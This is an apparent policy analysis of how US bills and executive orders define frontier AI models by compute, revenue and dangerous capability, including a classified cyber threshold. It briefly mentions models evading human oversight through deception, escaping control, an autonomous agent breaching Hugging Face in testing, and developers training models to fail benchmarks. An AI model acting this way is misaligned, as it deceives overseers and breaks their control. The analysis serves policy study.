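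The draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed outside organisation to check it. It would also override for three years state laws aimed at AI model development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The sponsors soon split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the safety rules in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July. The Act keeps the 10^26 training-compute threshold but changes the tests of company size. Every developer of a frontier model has basic duties, whatever its revenue. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10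 billion.

These tests are better suited to AI companies because they count spending. But they also require revenue, so a laboratory with no sales could spend $3 billion and remain in the lowest tier. It would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but not write a safety framework or submit to an audit.

Saxena describes the bill as setting obligations by what a system can do. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says they depend on the developer's size, which is closer to the bill's text. Dangerous capabilities matter only once a model's training compute is above 10^26 operations. The July bill gave cyber attacks more weight than the June draft had, by adding help with cyber weapons to its definition of catastrophic risk. The same clause in the June draft mentioned only chemical, biological,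 radiological and nuclear weapons, though the draft separately covered cyber attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The Secretary could not use this power on a model trained with compute just below the 10^26 threshold, even if it posed the same danger.

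At the start of December 2026, the bill was still far from becoming law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new outline would leave stricter state laws in force, but she had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for frontier safety rules but describes their timing and scope as uncertain under divided government.

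Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also drafted a federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory without sales could therefore qualify through its research spending.

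In early November, the bill was still a private draft that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. The government would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from control. The bill would also override some state laws that regulate Anthropic and other companies, which would benefit Anthropic.

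Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, measures compute in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The amount of compute a dollar threshold covers changes with prices, without any action by officials. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rent halves, developers can use twice as much compute before the law applies.

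The revenue test is a bigger problem for this bill because it excludes anything a company has not yet sold. Sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

### Where compute and capability diverge

Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute about 27 months later. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months per halving, but even at fourteen months the tenfold saving would take less than four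 years.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", can reduce the figure much faster. Suppose the teacher has 50 billion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so this takes 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total, including the compute used to generate the text, is 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 3 per cent of the EU threshold. It excludes the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

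A student usually falls short of its teacher in general but can come close in a narrow field such as mathematics or coding, so a distilled model is more likely to resemble Lantern than a leading general model. New York's legislature anticipated the problem, and the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour, the student in the example would cost well under $1 million, too little for that provision to apply. The EU guidelines address part of the problem at the lower threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, they count a smaller variant as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test.

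Training compute also excludes the computation done when a model is used. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 5 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it generates five million tokens on a problem, trying approaches and discarding those that fail, it needs 5 × 10^17. Using ten thousand times as much computation often produces a much better result, yet the model's training compute stays the same. This matters particularly for cyber attacks, because an attacker can have a model try repeatedly and needs only one attempt to succeed.

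OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded that September that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute. OpenAI appears to have started from a smaller model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where extra compute brought larger gains at the time. If GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 operations and GPT-5 used fewer, a law like California's would treat GPT-4.5 as a frontier model but not GPT-5.

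Both figures are Epoch's estimates, because OpenAI had not published the actual numbers. Epoch also expected the pattern to be temporary, since GPT-6 would probably use more compute again as developers scaled up reinforcement learning and built larger data centres. One pair of models is enough to show that a model trained with more compute isn't always more capable, but not that the general relationship between compute and capability has disappeared.

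### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all of these objections. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that regulators use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. The filter must miss few dangerous models, but it doesn't have to rank models correctly. The closer look must require little enough effort that including some harmless models does little damage.

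This defence is fairly convincing for the EU. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are both almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP, so which one used more compute doesn't affect their classification. A developer can contest the presumption if its model is above the threshold but not very capable, and the Commission can designate an unusually capable model below it. However, the arrangement depends on the Commission using these powers. It can only designate an efficient model that it knows about, and a small developer has no duty to announce one.

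The defence is weaker for the American state laws. Their threshold is ten times higher, so it is more likely to exclude a capable model, and officials have no second step at which to correct the error. Supporters can reply that the duties mostly concern transparency, and that a higher threshold limits them to a few companies that can afford to comply. That is a reason to let a law about published reports miss some capable models, but a poor reason to let the FRONTIER Act miss them, because its emergency power to stop a catastrophe depends on the same threshold.

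Any compute threshold must also change over time. A threshold meant to pick out the newest and least familiar models should rise as developers use more compute for training. One meant to catch models above a certain level of danger should fall, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

The FRONTIER Act tells a Commerce Department official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill allows the official only to raise it.

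Lowering the threshold would still be an inefficient way to find specialist models. To include Lantern, the threshold would have to fall below 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also bring in many ordinary models. Officials would then have to test them all for skill at cyber attack to find out which one mattered.

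## The 2023 US definition by three dangerous capabilities

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American state laws comes from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order created the category of "dual-use foundation model" and defined it by what the models can do. "Dual-use" is an older term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

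The definition starts with four general conditions. The model must have broad training data, be applicable in a wide range of contexts, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and "generally" use self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the training data, such as the next word, instead of relying on labels that people added. Most large language models meet all four, so the conditions mainly exclude small models and narrow ones. The size condition is vague, because "tens of billions" could start at 10 billion or 20 billion, and it excludes a distilled model with 8 billion parameters however dangerous that model is.

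The remaining condition is the decisive one. The model must show, or be easily modifiable to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
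- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Anderljung and colleagues had named similar dangers three months earlier, along with personalised disinformation, which the order doesn't list. But the order introduces its list with "such as", so an official could have argued that the definition also covered a model exceptionally good at disinformation or financial fraud.

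A model needs only one dangerous ability to qualify. Lantern, the hypothetical model that is mediocre at most things but the best at finding software flaws, is therefore a dual-use foundation model if it is large enough. It could be, because 40 billion parameters trained on about 21 trillion tokens would account for its 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The British definition from the same week excludes Lantern because it trails the leading models in general capability. Lantern would stay in the American category even if ten competitors overtook it, because the order doesn't compare models with one another.

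The order does not specify how high "high levels of performance" must be. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 10 in 100 can with a model's help. The model has doubled their success rate, but 90 in 100 still fail. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the model "substantially" lowers the barrier.

### Abilities a model could easily gain

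The words "could be easily modified to exhibit" extend the definition to capabilities that a model doesn't show now but could acquire with little work. Without those words, a developer could avoid the definition by testing a model before the last stage of training or by giving it poor instructions during the test.

Suppose again that a company uses 10^23 FLOP to make a 400-billion-parameter model expert at breaking into networks. This would cost about $140,000 at the chip speed and rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier. The American definition covers the original model even before anyone modifies it, if this counts as an easy modification.

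Whether it does is unclear, because the order doesn't define "easily" or indicate whose resources matter. A criminal gang may be able to afford $140,000, but it also needs suitable training data and someone who knows how to use it. The difficulty also depends on access to the model, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download, but outsiders can change a closed model only in the ways its developer allows.

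The order also leaves unclear whether adding a harness counts as modifying a model. It defines an "AI model" as a component of an information system and defines "AI system" separately. A harness can make Lantern better at finding flaws without changing its parameters, so a developer could argue that nobody has modified the model. But counting the harness would fit the purpose of the clause, since an attacker can easily add one.

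A developer would also struggle to prove that its model falls outside the definition, because failed attempts to modify the model are weak evidence that it can't be modified to have a dangerous capability. Read broadly, the definition covers nearly every large model.

### Abilities behind safeguards

A model still meets the definition even if its developer provides it with "technical safeguards that attempt to prevent users" from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. The definition treats a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to the same as one that answers. Officials therefore could not rely on testing the public product, because a refusal might conceal the ability.

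There are good reasons to ignore safeguards at this stage, because users sometimes get around them and they offer little protection if someone steals the weights. In a separate section on models with widely available weights, the White House named the removal of safeguards as a substantial security risk.

The definition gave a company with excellent safeguards the same status as one with none. This would have been a serious flaw if the definition had triggered a ban, but its main consequence was a duty to report. The reports had to describe safety measures, so the government could consider safeguards after classifying the model.

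A developer can still take a model out of the category by removing the ability itself. For example, a model trained without virology papers may never learn the dangerous material. But if a little extra training on those papers would give it the ability, the model could be "easily modified" and still qualifies.

### Reporting without a capability test

The government could start collecting reports before anyone settled these questions. The White House told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for which models companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Until the department set those conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

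This allowed early reporting, and the duty also covered companies that had only shown an intent to develop a potential dual-use foundation model. Commerce could also revise the threshold without new legislation.

This left a large gap between the definition and the reporting duty. Lantern meets the definition but used far less compute than the amount that triggered a report. In a draft reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds for models or computing clusters. In its first year, the general threshold could therefore give officials information about planned models but very little about the dangerous abilities of models already on the market.

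Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines. At 40 per cent of that capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations, enough to train a reportable model, in about 29 days.

The order contained a second category based on dangerous capability, for large models that could be useful in malicious cyber activity. Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained such models. The interim test was again 10^26 operations, together with a cluster of the size just described. It did not measure cyber skill, so it would have covered a large model that was poor at hacking and missed a small one that was good at it.

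### The lower threshold for biology

The order does not explain why the biological threshold is a thousand times lower. The most likely reason is that biological models are much smaller. They are trained on sequences, such as the order of units in DNA or proteins, and developers have far less of this data than of ordinary text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of sequence data takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula, just over the biological threshold. The same model would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. A threshold suited to leading language models would therefore miss almost every biological model.

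The order also called for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It commissioned the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could increase biological risks, including the risks from generative models trained on biological data.

The lower number is a domain-specific threshold expressed in compute. A general compute threshold counts every operation the same way, but this one also depends on what the developer trained the model on. The training data identifies the domain, and the amount of compute stands in for how capable the model is within it. An official can check both without running any biological tests.

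The lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences is still a rough measure, because it covers models trained on crop genomes as well as those trained on viruses. "Primarily" is also undefined, so a developer might escape the lower threshold by mixing in enough ordinary text. A model trained mainly on sequences may also fall outside the definition, because it may be neither "trained on broad data" nor useful in a wide range of contexts. The interim rule avoided this problem by applying to "any model" above the threshold.

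A more serious mismatch is that the order's own example of biological danger is a model that helps non-experts, but sequence models mostly help people who already know some biology. A novice would get more help from a chatbot that explains each step in plain language. Such a chatbot is trained on text, so its developer didn't have to report it to the government until its training reached 10^26 operations.

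The White House set no lower threshold for cyber attack, although it could have used the same method and set one for models trained mainly on computer code. Lantern's developer would therefore not have to report the model, even if it had trained Lantern on little besides code.

### What companies had to report

Companies above the thresholds had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both from attack. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability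 to copy itself.

The interim rule did not require companies to run tests they had not already chosen to run, and the reporting duty did not let the government block a release. Dangerous capabilities therefore influenced the questions in the reports more than they influenced which companies had to answer them.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act gives the president broad powers to influence domestic industry for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). For example, presidents can use it to put federal orders ahead of a company's other orders. Biden relied on section 705, which lets the government demand information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

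Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, argues that this stretched the Act too far. She accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but says the information must serve the Act's purposes. Presidents had used the Act for concrete shortages, such as ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, and AI was not in short supply. In her view, the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than help producing anything the military needed.

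In its draft rule, Commerce answered that makers of military equipment, satellites and cyber security software increasingly depend on AI, so the government needed to know whether advanced models were available, reliable and secure against attack, and whether adversaries could turn them into weapons. This is a reasonable case for asking about security and dangerous capabilities. Mehra overstates the opposite case when she cites the order's concerns about discrimination and labelling AI content, because those come from its general statements of policy, not from the reporting section. Her point about future regulation is stronger. She still thinks a narrower demand for information about security vulnerabilities, tied to foreign threats, could survive in court.

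### One survey and a draft rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The survey was meant to give the government key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. The rule for cloud companies was still a proposal.

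The Commerce Department's draft rule of September 2024 would have required companies to file quarterly reports on any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce kept the general threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. It expected compliance to take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies, a small burden for businesses of this size.

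The department does not appear to have made the rule final before President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. By then the capability definition had been in force for almost fifteen months but had never determined who had to report. The Act generally keeps survey answers confidential, so outsiders can't check what the companies disclosed about their models.

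Commerce's draft rule repeated the definition almost word for word, including the clauses on modification and safeguards. An export rule that the department issued five days before the revocation used a related label. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the export rule as covering the weights of certain advanced closed-weight "dual-use AI models". Companies would have had to comply with parts of it from 15 May 2025, but the department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

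The interim threshold outlasted the definition it was meant to serve, and the state laws use it to decide which models they cover. In California's law, similar dangers appear only in the description of catastrophic risk. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 made dangerous capability the test again, but only for cyber attacks.

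## The 2026 US definition by a classified cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates the category of "covered frontier model". A model is covered if its "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a classified threshold.

The order followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had reportedly found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos to about 50 organisations. It expanded the group to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*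 (2026). The order's procedure resembles this limited release, except that the government gets the model before the other early users.

### The wording of Section 3

The definition is in Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the scheme. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks.

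Their first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model should become a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials.

"Such a determination" could mean deciding where the threshold lies or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, takes it to mean the second. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the Director make both decisions. On either reading, the Director has to consult the other officials but doesn't need their agreement.

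The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

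The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one. If the government gets a model on 1 March and the partners get it on 31 March, the public might get it in April or in September.

Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, a legal commentary site, notes that the order couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because it doesn't invoke a statute that would allow one. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies.

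Section 2 directs CISA to help defenders obtain cyber security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These defenders are public bodies at federal, state and local level, and organisations that run critical infrastructure, for example community banks, local utilities and hospitals in rural areas. A designation therefore identifies a model as both a possible danger and a tool that defenders may need.

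### What the order leaves undefined

The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) gives the example of discovering or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (National Law Review, 2026) mentions automated hacking and "sophisticated system-control tactics". Both are reasonable guesses, but a model that is excellent at finding flaws and poor at using them to break in would fit Hickok's example and perhaps not National Law Review's.

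The order also doesn't specify a metric. The agencies could count the flaws a model finds, the share of test networks it breaks into, or the time it saves a skilled attacker. IAPS, a think tank, points out that the order leaves open which factors will decide whether a model is covered and how much of this the government will make public.

The threshold could be a fixed level of skill or depend on what other models can do. A fixed level fits the wording better, because the order requires the agencies to assess capabilities and doesn't mention comparing models. But the agencies also have to "maintain" the benchmarking process, which probably lets them revise the threshold.

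Unlike Biden's order, the 2026 order doesn't mention abilities that someone could easily add or that safeguards block. The NSA therefore has to decide whether to test a model with its refusals switched off and whether to count the improvement from a good harness. A developer might get a different answer if it asks before building its best harness rather than after.

The order also has no review date and no procedure for removing a model's designation. Suppose the NSA designates a model in 2026, and two years later anyone can download a free model that is better at hacking. Restricting the older model would then protect almost nobody, but it would still qualify under a fixed threshold. The omission matters less than it would in a law with permanent duties, because the framework mostly concerns the weeks before release. It would matter more if Congress or another agency later attached further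 restrictions to the designation.

The order includes no procedure for developers to appeal a designation, and it states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

Lantern, the hypothetical model that is mediocre at most tasks but the best at finding software flaws, could be a covered frontier model because the order refers to "AI models" without setting a minimum for training compute, size or general capability. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes covered frontier models using the wording of Britain's 2023 general-capability definition. That wording may well describe the models officials have in mind, but the order doesn't use it as the test.

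The agencies could probably designate Lantern even if its developer never contacted them. Developers take part in the framework voluntarily, but the instruction to assess models isn't limited to models they submit. The NSA could pay for access to a public model, or download an open-weight one, and run its tests. A designation at that stage would have little effect on access, because the model would already be available.

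### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls that draft nearly identical to the final order and reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. Trump postponed the signing because he did not want to risk impeding the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

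BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the May draft to the final order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and the final order allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the departments must consult, but neither change affects which models qualify.

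The difference between 90 and 30 days is large for a leading developer. At the recent pace of progress, a model that ties for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index falls 5 points behind in just under four months. A 90-day review would take about three-quarters of that time before even the trusted partners had the model, whereas a 30-day review takes about a quarter.

The government therefore has less time for testing. It can recover some of that time if developers submit models early, as the framework allows, but a model may still gain cyber skills in the last weeks of training. Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between the national security and anti-regulation factions in the administration.

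### Government requests before the framework

The government intervened in two releases before it had finished the framework. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, 2026, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

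The Center therefore considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly described the order as a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market has a reason to agree to the next request.

The two cases show that the government could influence a release without designating a model. But they don't show how the covered frontier model category works, because the framework didn't exist yet and nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether either model had reached a cyber threshold.

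### An unpublished framework

The government had until 1 August to define the category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed what counts as a frontier model among the open questions. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

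*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House has not published it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reviewed a draft.

The order requires only some of this secrecy. It calls for a classified benchmarking process, which covers the tests and perhaps the threshold, but it doesn't require the government to withhold the framework. It also lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

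Press reports differ on which models the government wants to see. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would cover only American developers' top-tier products and exempt lower-cost software. If so, officials would first select models by their general standing and then test those for cyber skill. Lantern would fit the order's definition, but officials might never test it.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA wants much broader access, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Broad access would suit the definition better, because the tests would then cover models like Lantern. Both reports may be accurate if the agency wants more access than the framework gives it.

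One developer, OpenAI, has publicly confirmed submitting a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. His statement doesn't show whether the NSA designated Astra or whether the review changed anything about its release. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose who took part.

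The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists three things that remained unclear: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies' cooperation.

Later AI policies have not clarified the category. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light regulatory approach. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and asked for a proposed legal definition of the term by late November. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the term currently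 has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, so it doesn't single out the most capable models.

A government task force will also report on standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its 120-day deadline falls in early 2027. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of the accord and agreed dates for some of the controls, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no decision on covered frontier models, and as of early December 2026 the government does not appear to have publicly designated any.

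### The case for a secret threshold

Publishing the test could reveal the government's cyber capabilities. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. If a published benchmark included twenty attacks on power-grid software, a foreign intelligence service could learn which weaknesses the NSA knows about and guess which ones the agency had missed.

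Semafor argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government early knowledge of upcoming models. That knowledge could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, so the government would want to keep it private anyway.

Developers can also train a model for a public test, and here they might do so to lower its score. Suppose a model qualifies if it completes 60 of 100 published tasks. A developer whose model completes 70 could train it to fail eleven of them, and the model would be just as useful to an attacker on everything else. This is much harder when the tasks are secret.

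These arguments are stronger for keeping the tasks secret than for keeping the threshold secret. Someone who has never seen the tasks would learn very little from the number 60. A developer who knew the number might try to make its model worse at hacking in general, but that would at least reduce the danger.

Publishing the designations would reveal a little more, because outsiders could estimate the threshold by running their own cyber tests. If the government designated a model that scored 62 on those tests but not one that scored 55, outsiders could infer that the threshold was roughly between those scores. They would then know about how capable a model must be to worry the NSA, but not which software weaknesses the agency knows about.

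There is hardly any security case for withholding the framework, because an adversary gains nothing useful from knowing how a company applies, when the 30 days begin or how officials choose trusted partners. Semafor instead defends withholding it on the grounds that the study of AI safety is too young for the government to have much worth hiding. If that is true, the framework would be easy to publish.

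### The case against

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. The order partly meets this objection by letting developers ask about unfinished models. But an answer about one model doesn't give developers a rule for planning the next. A company deciding whether to spend $100 million on training can't tell whether it could sell the model immediately or would first have to go through a review and a staged release.

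Large developers can at least ask officials they already know. The forty people who made Lantern may not realise they should ask, because their model looks unremarkable by most measures. Hickok adds that even a model's developers may not learn how it scored if they lack security clearance. De Mooy also worries that customers such as banks and health systems can't judge whether a government decision might suddenly cut off a model they depend on.

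The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. A mistake would be particularly hard to notice if it wrongly put a model below the threshold, for example because a fault in the test kept the model out of a network it could otherwise have broken into. The developer would have no reason to complain, and nobody else would see the result.

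It isn't unusual for one agency to both interpret and apply a standard. The Department of Energy did so when it decided which electric motors were "small", but manufacturers could read its interpretation and challenge it in court. The 2026 order leaves out other checks that might make up for the secrecy. Hickok notes that it doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

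Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect, because without published criteria an outsider would struggle to tell a biased choice from a fair one. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials provide a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. Neither warning is evidence that such favouritism has occurred.

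In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that have read the framework can plan for it better than competitors who have to guess what to prepare and how long to allow.

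This advantage has limits. The companies that saw the draft make the models most likely to qualify, so it was sensible to consult them. Constantin's account also suggests that they reviewed the framework, not the classified thresholds. The government could remove most of the advantage by publishing the document.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive about the order. It considers a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold a firmer basis for review than the definition in Biden's 2023 order. That definition named dangerous abilities but never had a test that decided who must report. However, anyone could read it and point out its flaws, whereas outsiders have to trust that the NSA's benchmark separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

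### A public screening line

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified. She proposes a public threshold that developers can use to tell whether to expect a review, followed by classified tests that determine the outcome. Export controls have long worked similarly. The government published limits on the key length of encryption products and the performance of computers, so companies could work out their obligations while officials kept their assessment methods secret.

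For example, the government might ask for a review of any model that solves at least 30 per cent of the tasks in a public cyber benchmark. If companies released forty models in a year, perhaps twelve would reach that score, and the NSA would designate four of them. The developers of the other twenty-eight would know that they could probably release their models without a review, and nobody would learn anything about the secret tasks.

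The public line would have to be well below the secret threshold, because some models will do worse on the public tasks than on the classified ones. Officials would therefore have to review more models that turn out to be harmless. A developer could also train its model to fail the public tasks, so officials would need to change the tasks regularly and test some models that score below the line.

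The comparison with export controls works better for compute than for cyber skill. A manufacturer chooses the exact length of an encryption key, whereas a model's hacking skill has to be tested, and the result varies with the harness and the tester's effort. Training compute is easier to know in advance, but a compute screen would miss Lantern.

De Mooy acknowledges this problem. She would combine any public threshold with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training, and consideration of how widely a company releases the model. Officials could also update the criteria, and they would need to, as the supercomputer controls of the 1990s showed.

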